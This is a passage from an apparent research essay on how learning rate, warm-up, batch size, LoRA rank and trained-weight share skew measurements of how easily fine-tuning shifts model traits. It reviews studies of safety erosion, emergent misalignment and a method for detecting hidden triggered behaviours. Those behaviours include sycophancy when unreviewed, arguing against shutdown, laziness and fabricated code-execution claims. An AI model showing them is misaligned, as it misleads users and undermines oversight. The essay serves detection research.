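Suppose the flattery experimenter uses batches of ten for one epoch, and the model starts to flatter once certain weights have moved by 10⁻³. At a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the rate Domingues and colleagues used, that takes at least 100 updates, or 1,000 examples. At 2 × 10⁻⁴, the rate Kane and colleagues used, it takes at least five updates, or 50 examples, a twentieth as many for the same trait.

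Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that train it to behave as an "absolutely obedient agent" but contain nothing harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model complied with 45.77% of harmful requests. With the best settings the team found, it complied with none and scored the same on a test of general usefulness. If the threshold for a shift is 40% compliance, ten examples are enough with the ordinary settings but not with the best ones. The team varied batch size and other settings along with the learning rate, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the learning rate.

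A high learning rate can make a small dataset look effective by damaging the model. Kim and colleagues counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe to get their 45.77%, so nonsense would count too, although a language-model judge also found the responses more harmful (3.2 compared with 1.0 on a five-point scale). Discarding incoherent responses can make a behaviour look more common than it is. If 160 of 200 responses are incoherent and 24 of the other 40 flatter the user, the elicitation rate is 60%, although only 12% of all the responses are coherent flattery.

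### When one rate favours one trait

A low learning rate raises every count, but it distorts a comparison between two traits only when their datasets respond differently to the same change in rate. If halving the rate doubled both counts, their ratio would stay the same.

A model with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Let the loss be ½λ(w − w*)², where w* is the best value and λ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. The gradient is λ(w − w*), so a dataset with a larger λ has larger gradients at the same distance from w*. Each update of plain gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηλ. If λ is 10 for flattery and 2 for careless medical advice, covering 90% of the distance takes this many updates:

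| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 4 | 1 | 4 | never | never |
| Careless medical advice | 22 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Flattery looks eleven times as easy to shift as the other behaviour at a learning rate of 0.1, but less than twice as easy at 0.15. At 0.25 it looks impossible, because each update overshoots by more than the last. When each behaviour is trained at its own best rate, both take one update.

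AdamW cancels out much of the difference in gradient size, but not disagreement between gradients. If every batch pushes a weight in the same direction, 100 updates move it by about 100η, where η is the learning rate. If the direction is random each time, the typical distance is only about 10η. Datasets probably differ in how much their gradients agree, as Je and Raffel's gradient similarities suggest. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a single sample is enough to locate the gradient direction that preserves safety, while updates for ordinary tasks spread over a much wider part of the parameter space.

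Two behaviours of one model can also differ in how far the weights can move before the behaviour is lost. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, it stopped refusing harmful requests well before it lost its general usefulness. They also found that the loss rises more steeply around the original weights on harmful prompts than on benign ones, which corresponds to a larger λ in the one-weight model.

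The clearest example in emergent misalignment comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Lowering the learning rate to 0.03 times the default when training GPT-4o on insecure code kept 97.7% of the insecure-coding skill but removed 76.5% of the broad misalignment. An experimenter who used only the low rate would conclude that the examples easily teach insecure coding but barely cause misalignment. The skill may still be sensitive to the rate. Other models in the paper learned most of it early in training, so GPT-4o may have had more than enough training to learn it at either rate.

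### Safety loss at two learning rates

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, compared two rates on a larger scale. They fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven ordinary tasks, at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. Their measure was

ΔASR = ASR after fine-tuning − ASR before

where ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that succeed. The higher rate made ΔASR substantially larger for all three models and most of the tasks. It also gave better task accuracy in most cases, so someone choosing a rate for the task alone would tend to choose the one that did more damage to safety.

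An earlier study concluded that people fine-tuning on ordinary tasks were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. *DataRx* suggests that the study may have underestimated the risk because it used conservative learning rates and models with strong safety training. The starting model does matter. Before any fine-tuning, harmful requests on one benchmark succeeded 65.5% of the time with Mistral, compared with 12.75% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen, and Mistral became substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate.

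These results show that the learning rate affects how much safety a model loses, but not that it would change how two traits rank. There is some evidence that rankings are more stable across learning rates than the amount of damage is. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides Dolly, a general instruction dataset, into five groups by how much each should threaten safety, and trains Qwen3-8B on each group. At every learning rate tested, the groups it ranks as riskier did more damage. But at 10⁻⁵ even the riskiest group gave an attack success rate of only 13.9%. None of the five would have reached a threshold of 20%, so a count of the examples needed to reach it could not have ranked them. The groups also come from one dataset and affect one behaviour, so they probably respond to the learning rate more similarly than flattery and careless medical advice would.

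A direct test would train each of several traits at a range of learning rates and compare the example counts at each trait's best rate. No published study seems to have done this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) observes that researchers usually run safety experiments once, with fixed settings, and have generally not explored the learning rate.

### A parallel from LoRA variants

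Many papers propose variants of LoRA and report that these beat the original, sometimes by a wide margin. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 of these studies and found that 46 used one fixed learning rate. Only one study tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

They then retested nine variants and ordinary LoRA under one protocol. They trained four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters on mathematics, commonsense questions, code and instruction following. The learning rates covered about three orders of magnitude, with four values in each. On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the best accuracies of all ten methods on mathematics were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. They also tested four of the variants on the larger models, where the gap between the best and worst method was at most 1.81 points with rank-128 adapters. When they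 varied the rank on one of these models, Gemma-3-1B, the gap reached 2.15 points.

The best learning rates were much further apart. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter from the largest components of the original weights, needed a rate about a tenth of ordinary LoRA's. The table shows both methods' accuracy (%) on mathematics for Gemma-3-1B with a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
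|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.1 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| PiSSA | 13.7 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 15.5 | 9.6 |

PiSSA is ahead by 4.6 points at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and LoRA is ahead by 4.3 points at 1.1 × 10⁻³. With each at its own best rate, they differ by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. Testing only one of the first two rates could therefore have made either method look clearly better, depending on which rate was used.

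Lee and colleagues attribute the differences in best learning rate to curvature. In classical theory, an efficient learning rate lies between 1/λ and 2/λ, where λ here is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, and training diverges above 2/λ. They measured λ at the start of training for five variants that change only the adapter's starting values. PiSSA's λ was about ten times that of ordinary LoRA, which matches its tenfold lower best rate. The match was looser for two other variants, which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a rate only 18 times lower.

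He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached a similar conclusion from over 3,000 experiments with 20 variants. Performance was more sensitive to the learning rate than to the other settings, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. A few may still be better. Lee and colleagues mention a reported gain of about 2% for LoRA-One, even after a thorough search over rates. Methods for keeping a model safe during fine-tuning can also be sensitive to the learning rate. According to *AsFT* (2025), two that rely on extra safety data work well only within a narrow range of rates.

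The comparison that worries the flattery experimenter is like the one in the table, but with two traits in place of the two methods. The parallel is limited because Lee and colleagues tested different methods on the same data, while she uses one method on different data. They also had little reason to expect one adapter to be much better than another, but two traits may well differ after tuning.

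The best learning rate is also harder to define for a trait than for accuracy. Lee and colleagues could choose the rate with the highest accuracy, because higher accuracy is always better. For flattery, the natural choice is the rate with the lowest n*, as long as the model's responses remain coherent. The experimenter should try the same number of rates for each trait, because the lowest of many noisy counts tends to be too low.

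### Adapters and full fine-tuning

A learning rate that is low for a LoRA adapter can be high for full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. The main source on this difference is *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Thinking Machines, a company that runs a fine-tuning service. The company trained 14 Llama and Qwen models both ways at a range of rates. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (9.8 times in the fitted formula), regardless of model size. The paper's supervised experiments measured loss rather than behaviour, but it cites an earlier study that scored sampled answers and also found a tenfold difference.

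By this rule, Domingues and colleagues' adapters, trained at 10⁻⁵, correspond to full fine-tuning at about 10⁻⁶. Two teams that report the same learning rate may therefore have trained their models very differently if one used LoRA and the other full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA, then conclude that LoRA works poorly. An experimenter who made this mistake when trying to shift a behaviour would conclude that the shift needs many examples.

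Using the same learning rate for full fine-tuning and LoRA could make the LoRA adapter look safer than it is. Kim and colleagues found that unsafe responses fell from 15.96% with full fine-tuning to 3.72% with LoRA. If they used the same rate for both, the adapter may have produced fewer unsafe responses only because it learned less.

The best learning rate may also depend on the adapter's rank. *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the best rate changes by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, while *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* says it shifts whenever the adapter's size changes.

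### The slow start of an adapter

The tenfold rule is for longer runs. For runs of fewer than about 100 updates, Thinking Machines suggests a factor of about 15, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. The suggested factor is higher because the matrix B in the correction BA starts at zero, and changes to A have almost no effect while B is small.

We can see the size of this effect by replacing each matrix with a single number. Let b start at 0 and a at a₀, and let each grow by η per update. After t updates,

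ba = ηt · (a₀ + ηt)

The product of the LoRA matrices A and B grows at first in proportion to the number of updates, and later in proportion to its square. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the entries of A usually start at a scale of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, an entry of that size takes about 78 updates to double. Going from four updates to 64 therefore multiplies the product by about 28, whereas proportional growth would multiply it by 16. If every run uses the same learning rate, runs on the smallest datasets are disproportionately undertrained, and the learning curve looks steeper than it would with full fine-tuning.

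### Warm-up in very short runs

Many recipes add a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first few updates to avoid early instability. People often set its length as a fixed number of updates, which causes problems when there are few fine-tuning examples.

Suppose the recipe uses a batch size of 16 and runs for one epoch. The learning rate is 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its maximum over the first five updates, and then stays constant.

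| Training examples | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Highest rate reached | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average rate | 30% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| Equivalent updates at the maximum rate | 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 62 |

The run with 64 examples ends before the warm-up does. The set of 1,024 examples is 16 times as large but gets 31 times as much training, measured by the sum of the learning rates across updates. If the warm-up starts from zero, the four updates in the 64-example run have an average learning rate of 30% of the maximum.

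In any run longer than the warm-up, the warm-up adds the equivalent of two full updates, or 32 examples, to the count, which can distort comparisons between traits. If flattery needs the equivalent of four full updates and careless medical advice needs 40, the counts without a warm-up are 64 and 640, a ratio of 10. With the warm-up they are 96 and 672, a ratio of 7. A fixed warm-up therefore makes traits look more alike than they are, and it proportionally inflates the count most for traits that need the fewest examples.

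If the learning rate falls linearly to zero after the warm-up, longer runs also average about 50% of the maximum rate, so the run with 64 examples no longer has a lower average rate than they do. But its last step is its largest, while the longer runs end on steps close to zero.

Warm-up and decay should therefore each take a fixed share of the planned updates, so that the average rate and the shape of the schedule are the same at every dataset size. A 5% warm-up would last about three updates for 1,024 examples and less than one for 64, so the experimenter can leave it out at the smaller size. She could also keep the rate constant throughout, as Thinking Machines did. A constant rate of half the starting value roughly matches a linear decay to zero, as in the longer *BLOCK-EM* runs. If every run has the same number of updates, every dataset size gets the same schedule and the problem doesn't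 arise.

### Batch size

With the number of epochs fixed, a batch eight times as large means an eighth as many updates. A higher learning rate can make up for much of this, as Lee and colleagues' results for ordinary LoRA on Gemma-3-1B show (accuracy in per cent):

| Batch size | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.2 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
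| Learning rate 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11.7 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Best rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Accuracy at the best rate | 20.0 | 20.5 | 20.3 |

At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the smallest batch size does four points better than the largest, but at 1.1 × 10⁻³ it does almost nine points worse. When each batch size is trained at its best learning rate, batch size makes little difference. Lee and colleagues describe the best rate as proportional to the batch size. Here it rises 5.6-fold when the batch size grows eightfold, which is roughly proportional given the gaps between the rates they tried.

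A higher learning rate can't fully compensate for very large batches. Lee and colleagues found that LoRA's best achievable performance falls when the batch is too large. In an experiment with 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch grew, and that a higher rank didn't help. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches.

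Batch size may also affect some behaviours more than others. Kim and colleagues found that larger batches led to fewer unsafe responses, even when extra epochs brought the models to a similar level of usefulness. This makes it hard to compare two traits trained with different batch sizes, even if the number of updates is the same.

When computing power is limited, Lee and colleagues recommend fixing the batch size at a small or medium value and tuning the learning rate. A small batch is better for a learning curve that starts at 25 examples, because with so few examples a batch size of 16 gives the model only two updates per epoch, while a batch size of four gives it seven.

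## Adapter rank and the share of weights that are trained

The experimenter also decides how much of the model can change. With a LoRA adapter, she sets this through the rank, and she can limit it further by training only a random share of the adapter's weights. Either choice can change n*. A small adapter might lack the capacity to learn what the examples teach. Changing the rank or share can also change the size of each update, which is easier to overlook.

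Written in full, LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

where r is the rank and α is a constant that the experimenter sets. Together, B and A have r(d_in + d_out) entries. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that makes 8,192 trainable parameters at rank 1 and 262,144 at rank 32. The matrix itself has 16.8 million entries, so the two adapters are 0.05% and 1.6% of its size.

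### A rank sweep can change the step size

Suppose a researcher trains flattery at ranks 1 and 32 to see whether the larger adapter needs fewer examples. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A. At the start of training, the pieces all push the model's output in the same direction, so 32 of them have about 32 times the effect of one. Dividing the product by r cancels this. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 for every rank and found that the learning curves were almost identical early in training, so close that the team worried a bug was keeping the rank setting from taking effect.

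But many experimenters raise α along with the rank. Kane and colleagues used an α of 16 at rank 16 in one set of experiments and 64 at rank 32 in another. If α always equals r, the multiplier α/r stays at 1 and does not shrink to offset the extra pieces that a higher rank adds. The table shows what changes between rank 1 and rank 32 with an optimiser like AdamW.

| Scaling rule | Multiplier at rank 1 | Multiplier at rank 32 | Effect of the first update at rank 32, relative to rank 1 | Best learning rate at rank 32, relative to rank 1 |
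|---|---|---|---|---|
| α/r, with α fixed at 32 | 32 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| α/√r, with α fixed at 32 | 32 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0.42 |
| α/r, with α = r | 1 | 1 | 32 | 0.18 |

The last two columns follow from the scaling rules in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, which are approximations for wide models and simplified Adam. The best learning rate falls by less than the first update grows because A soon starts to move too, and that part of the change depends on the square of the learning rate. In the paper's tests on Llama-3.2-1B, the best rate fell as rank rose when the multiplier was 1, and stayed about the same when it was 1/r. This largely explains why Thinking Machines saw little change in the best rate across ranks.

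A rank sweep with α = r and a single learning rate therefore also varies the step size. If a model needs 400 examples to learn flattery at rank 1 and 50 at rank 32, the larger steps could explain the whole difference. Fixing α mostly avoids this problem. But in the same paper's experiments with the 1/r multiplier, learning rates only slightly above the best one made training diverge, so a carelessly chosen rate could still spoil the comparison.

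The middle row of the table is rank-stabilised scaling, which its inventors proposed to keep training stable at larger ranks. In plain gradient descent, the multiplier scales both the gradient that B receives and B's effect on the output. The first update's effect is therefore proportional to r times the square of the multiplier, and a multiplier of 1/√r keeps it constant across ranks. AdamW cancels most of the gradient's size, so the multiplier counts only once, and 1/r keeps the effect constant at the start of training. This doesn't settle which rule is better over a whole run. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping) cites work in which the default 1/r rule made higher ranks underperform.

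Two teams using the same rank and learning rate may still take steps of different sizes if their values of α differ. Thinking Machines shows that the initial slope of the learning curve depends on the product of α, the learning rate of B and the starting scale of A. Doubling α therefore speeds up early learning about as much as doubling the learning rate. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that LoRA needs high learning rates only because people set α too low. At a learning rate suited to full fine-tuning, the best α was 256 or more in all four settings tested.

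### When the adapter runs out of room

Thinking Machines also tested when a low rank slows learning. It trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 for one epoch on two large datasets, one of instructions and one of reasoning, choosing the best learning rate for each. High-rank adapters learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed the same loss curve at first and then fell behind, which tended to happen sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly.

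A rough calculation suggests that most experiments on behaviour stay well within this limit. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so at Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, it could store 6 million bits. Thinking Machines puts the typical loss at about 1 bit per token, so 1,000 flattering replies of 200 tokens each contain about 200,000 bits. It would take about 30,000 such replies to fill the adapter, and the model doesn't have to memorise every word of a reply to learn to flatter.

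Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the capacity of adapters directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's figure was not measured on adapters. They trained the adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence carried exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no sequence helped to predict another. If a trained model could encode a sequence in 300 bits, it had memorised the other 404. They defined capacity as the largest total memorised at any of several dataset sizes.

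On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Larger adapters stored more bits per parameter, with 3.40 at rank 16 and 2.39 at rank 1. The rank-16 adapter also has 16 times as many parameters, so it held about 23 times as much in total. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, so 2 bits is a reasonable figure for the calculation above.

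These limits are for very long training, however. On the small model, readings after 16,000 updates were still 14–34% below those after 256,000. Someone who fine-tunes for a few hundred updates is much more likely to be limited by the length of training than by the adapter's storage capacity.

A trait might still reach a limit earlier. By Donoway and colleagues' figures for elicitation, LoRA starts to fall behind full fine-tuning at 0.01–0.1 bits of excess description length per parameter, or 30,000 to 300,000 bits for this adapter. If training extracts 0.2 bits per token from the 1,000 flattering replies, the total is 40,000 bits, which is within that range. So a rank-1 adapter could raise the number of examples needed to shift flattery, even though it has ample room to store them. It could also distort a comparison with another trait whose examples are much longer or more varied, because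 it would hold back only that trait.

At the other end, a higher rank may change less than its parameter count suggests. Awofeso and colleagues measured how many directions an update really uses with its stable rank:

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

The numerator is the sum of the squares of M's singular values, which measure the matrix's strength in each of its directions. The denominator is the square of the largest singular value. If a rank-32 update has one singular value of 10 and 31 of size 1, its stable rank is only 131/100, or 1.31. The team trained two sizes of RoBERTa, an older language model, on three language tasks at every scale from rank 1 to full rank, tuning the learning rate each time. The stable rank of the updates grew much more slowly than the nominal rank. Going from rank 16 to rank 32 therefore doubles the number of adapter parameters, but the trained update may use hardly any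 more directions.

### Training a few weights chosen at random

An adapter's rank can't go below 1, but it is possible to train far fewer weights than a rank-1 adapter has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, another paper led by Donoway, trained randomly chosen parameters and measured how far this closed the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap. Closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands, about as many as a rank-1 adapter has for a single matrix of the size above.

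If the original model scores 40% on a task and full fine-tuning brings it to 80%, closing half of the gap means reaching 60%. "Up to" half means that this is the best result for so few parameters, not the typical one. The paper reports that the share of the gap closed follows a logistic curve in the number of trained parameters, across model families, sizes and kinds of task. The tasks tested ability, so the numbers may differ for a trait.

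The result makes most sense if the model can already do the task and training only has to steer it, because a hundred parameters can store little new information. Training so few parameters at an ordinary learning rate also changes a model little, so these runs presumably needed a much higher one.

Two other papers find that training a randomly chosen set of weights works surprisingly well. *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) reports that randomly masking an adapter can remove up to 87% of its trainable parameters with little loss of performance. Rios et al. (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, found that training a random subset of a model's own weights was competitive with a LoRA adapter of similar size. They suggest that the number of trained parameters matters more than their arrangement. Tan and colleagues' results partly conflict with this, because their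 adapters of equal size stored different amounts depending on which layers they modified.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane and colleagues turned random subsets of weights into a test for hidden behaviours, which they call limited-parameter fine-tuning. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of the behaviour they suspect, but update only a random share p of the trainable weights. Training normally lasts 100 steps, with a test on held-out prompts every ten. They then divide the behaviour score by the score of a copy in which every trainable weight was free to change:

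R(p) = (score after training a share p) / (score after training all of the weights)

They call this ratio recovered elicitability (R). If a model scores 30 after training 5% of the weights and 60 after training all of them, R is 0.5. They predict that a behaviour already latent in the model will recover with a smaller share of the weights trained than a behaviour the model lacks. To check this, they repeat the procedure with control models that lack the behaviour, or with control behaviours that the model is not known to have.

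The team first built five model organisms from Qwen3-8B as test cases, each paired with a control trained to behave well regardless of the prompt. One was the model mentioned earlier that was sycophantic only when told that nobody would review its answers. The other four had the same trigger but different behaviours: omitting obvious risks, being lazy, arguing against an AI's shutdown, and giving impulsive advice. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 responses each, exposed the hidden behaviour no more clearly in the organisms than in the controls.

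After fine-tuning on 450 examples with only 5% of the weights trainable, every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when 3–10% of the weights were trainable. The pairs weren't perfectly matched. Each organism's original training set had about 7,200 examples and its control's about 3,600, with the same batch size and number of epochs, so the organisms had been through about twice as many updates.

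A second test avoids that problem by comparing the organisms with each other. The team trained each organism on all five sets of examples, again with 5% of the weights. Four of the five organisms nearly matched the score from full fine-tuning on their own hidden behaviour, but not on the other four behaviours.

Laziness was the exception. None of the organisms learned it well, not even the one that already had it. The gap between that organism and its control was largest when 10–50% of the weights were trained. Kane and colleagues suspect the format is the cause, because laziness means leaving a list unfinished, while the other behaviours appear in prose. Laziness also has a different kind of scoring rubric. At 5%, comparing the organism with its control still revealed the laziness, but someone without a control model would probably have missed it.

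The next test used seven AuditBench models, which other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B and then trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. This time, the examples showed behaviour that was related to each model's hidden behaviour but not identical to it. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, they showed an assistant dismissing safety reviews and urging companies to release systems quickly. With 200 examples, all seven models picked up the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10–20% of the adapter's weights were trainable.

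**Gemma and Qwen.** Nobody had deliberately planted the behaviours in the last two tests. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several turns of failing at a problem. Kane and colleagues trained Gemma and two models of similar size that don't show this tendency, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, on 450 distressed answers to puzzles. Gemma matched its full fine-tuning score with 15–25% of the adapter's weights, while neither of the others matched theirs with 25% or less.

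They also trained Gemma to answer in Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both of these behaviours. Greek answers first appeared at 10% and bird references at 15%.

The Qwen test is the most convincing because its results can be checked against another team's large automated search for prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B misbehave. The search found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it hadn't run. It found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, after roughly a million attempts at each. Kane and colleagues trained the model on 500 examples of each behaviour, and all three behaviours started with scores of 1 or less. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for fabricated code execution (95% interval 0.50–0.78) and 0.00 for both control behaviours. R reached 0.24 for lashing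 out at 10% and 0.11 for drug recommendations at 15%.

One weakness of the comparison is that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the examples of fabricated execution, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other two sets. Differences in writing style could account for part of the gap, although they seem unlikely to explain all of a difference between 0.64 and 0.00.

### Why Gemma needs 5% in one test and 15–25% in another

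Kane and colleagues give two figures for the share of weights Gemma needs to learn distress: 15–25% when they compare Gemma with other models, and 5% when they compare distress with Greek and birds. They use the same model and distress examples for both figures and don't explain why the two differ. The scores behind the 5% figure suggest that it depends heavily on how recovery is measured.

Gemma scored 15 for distress before fine-tuning and 35 after training with 5% of the weights. When all the weights were trained, its score peaked at 61 after 20 steps and fell to 39 by the end. The ratio R uses the final score as its denominator, so this decline raises R. R also doesn't subtract the starting score, so a model with no fine-tuning would get an R of 0.38. The table shows how much these choices change R.

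| | Compared with the final score of 39 | Compared with the peak of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, ratio of scores | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 5% of the weights, ratio of scores | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 5% of the weights, share of the gain over 15 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

(The published 0.89 differs from the 0.90 here because the scores are rounded.) Depending on the measure, training 5% of the weights recovers from under half of the behaviour to nearly all of it. The interval for the published figure is also wide, from 0.60 to 1.27. Training 5% is enough if a ratio of 0.89 counts as "comparable". Matching or exceeding the score from full training takes a larger share, such as the 10–25% that gave scores of 42–51.

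The distress result is still some evidence, because the controls, Greek and bird references, stayed below 1 at the same share. But the controls started at 0 and distress at 15, so comparing only the ratios exaggerates the difference. Qwen's fabricated code execution doesn't have this problem.

### A gap that opens and closes

In all of these tests, the difference between behaviours is clearest at an intermediate share of trainable weights, because the model learns none of the behaviours when the share is too small and all of them when it is large enough. For example, suppose the elicitation rate after 100 steps on 450 examples follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of the share, with log-odds that rise by 1.5 with each doubling. Suppose also that a hidden behaviour reaches a 50% rate when 4% of the weights are trainable, and a new behaviour when 16% are.

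| Share of weights trained | 1% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | 4.7% | 50.0% | 81.8% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| New behaviour | 0.2% | 4.7% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| Gap in points | 4.5 | 45.3 | 63.5 | 45.3 | 4.5 |

At a threshold of 50%, an experimenter who trains 1% of the weights would find 450 examples too few for either behaviour. If she trains 8%, they would be enough for the hidden behaviour only, and if she trains 64%, they would be enough for both. She could therefore report a large difference between the traits or none, depending only on the share of weights she trains.

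The gap narrows partly because of how R is defined. When all of the weights are trainable, the score is divided by itself, so R is 1 for every behaviour. Raw scores are better evidence that the gap really narrows. Kane and colleagues report raw scores for the five model organisms, and the difference from the controls was usually largest when 3–10% of the weights were trainable, but they didn't run the controls with all of the weights trainable.

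### Fewer weights or smaller steps

Training a smaller share of the weights also shrinks the effect of each update. AdamW moves every trained weight by roughly the learning rate, so if only a random 5% of the weights are trained, an early update changes the loss about 5% as much, on average, as it would if all of them were. Training 5% of an adapter at the Gemma experiments' learning rate of 10⁻⁴ may therefore resemble training all of it at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Kane and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed while they varied the share, so their results can't separate the effect of training fewer weights from the effect of weaker updates.

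Limited capacity probably doesn't explain why Gemma learned no Greek when only 5% of the adapter's weights were trained. A rank-32 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 96 million parameters, and 5% of that is nearly 5 million. At 2 bits each, they could store almost 10 million bits, far more than 450 ordinary answers contain, and Gemma is a larger model. Training 5% of a rank-32 adapter trains as many parameters as a complete adapter of rank 1.6 would have. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that complete rank-1 adapters were enough to produce general misalignment. With α fixed, the 1/r multiplier compensates for a low rank, but nothing in Kane and colleagues' method compensates for training a small share of the weights.

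Training the whole adapter at a range of lower learning rates would be a direct check. If distress still appeared well before Greek, training a random subset of the weights would be one of several ways to slow training enough to see the difference. The method would be no less useful for finding hidden behaviours, but the share of weights trained and the learning rate would partly measure the same thing.

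### From shares of weights to counts of examples

Kane and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and counted training steps, so the share of weights a behaviour needs is not a measure of how many examples it needs. In the Gemma test, 100 steps in batches of 16 made 1,600 presentations, so the model saw each of the 450 examples about 3.6 times. It might have learned distress from 50 of them. Finding n*, the number of examples needed to reach the threshold, would require fixing the share and varying the number of distinct examples. Behaviours could well rank differently by n* than by share.

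It isn't always clear which total the share is measured against. The paper's abstract describes it as a share of LoRA parameters, but the account of the five model organisms refers to total parameters, and a footnote implies that only the later tests used adapters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 5% would be 400 million weights if the share is of total parameters and about 5 million if it is of LoRA parameters, so the best share in one test can't simply be carried over to another.

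Kane and colleagues also say that they haven't established how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour. It succeeded with all seven AuditBench models, but a method that works on only 65% of models would do so about one time in twenty. The seven were also the clearest cases from an initial 13. Under criteria it had registered in advance, the team kept only models that showed their behaviour in more than half of their responses to trigger prompts and much more often than the original model did. The six excluded behaviours included flattery and deferring to users' mistakes, so we can infer little from these results about how the test would work on the trait the experimenter started with.

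## The make-up of the training examples

Even if an experimenter uses the same recipe to train flattery and careless medical advice, the training examples differ. The counts may then differ because of the traits themselves or because of how the two datasets happened to be written. With only one dataset for each trait, she can't tell which.

The table describes two invented datasets that a careful person might well produce.

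| | Flattery | Careless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 1,000 | 200, with five answers to each |
| Topics | essays, business plans, poems, code | medicine |
| Type of request | "What do you think of this?" | "What should I do?" |
| Typical answer | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
| How blatant the trait is | praise in every sentence | one wrong dose |
| Writer of the answers | one language model | a different language model |
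| Share of answers showing the trait | 100% | 80%, because some came out safe |

Any of the factors in these rows could change a count, so she needs several independently written datasets for each trait. Suppose three flattery datasets give counts of 60, 120 and 240, and three medical datasets give 150, 300 and 600. With only one dataset for each trait, the reported ratio of medical to flattery could have been anywhere from 0.6 to 10. Averaging on a logarithmic scale gives 120 for flattery and 300 for medical, a ratio of 2.5, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 12. With eight datasets for each trait and the same spread, the interval would run from 1.2 to 5.3.

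A spread that wide isn't far-fetched, given how differently the two selections from one bad-advice dataset, described at the start, affected a model.

### Uniform and varied examples

Uniform examples should shift a model faster than varied ones, because their gradients are similar. But training on varied examples makes the model less likely to associate the trait with a single topic.

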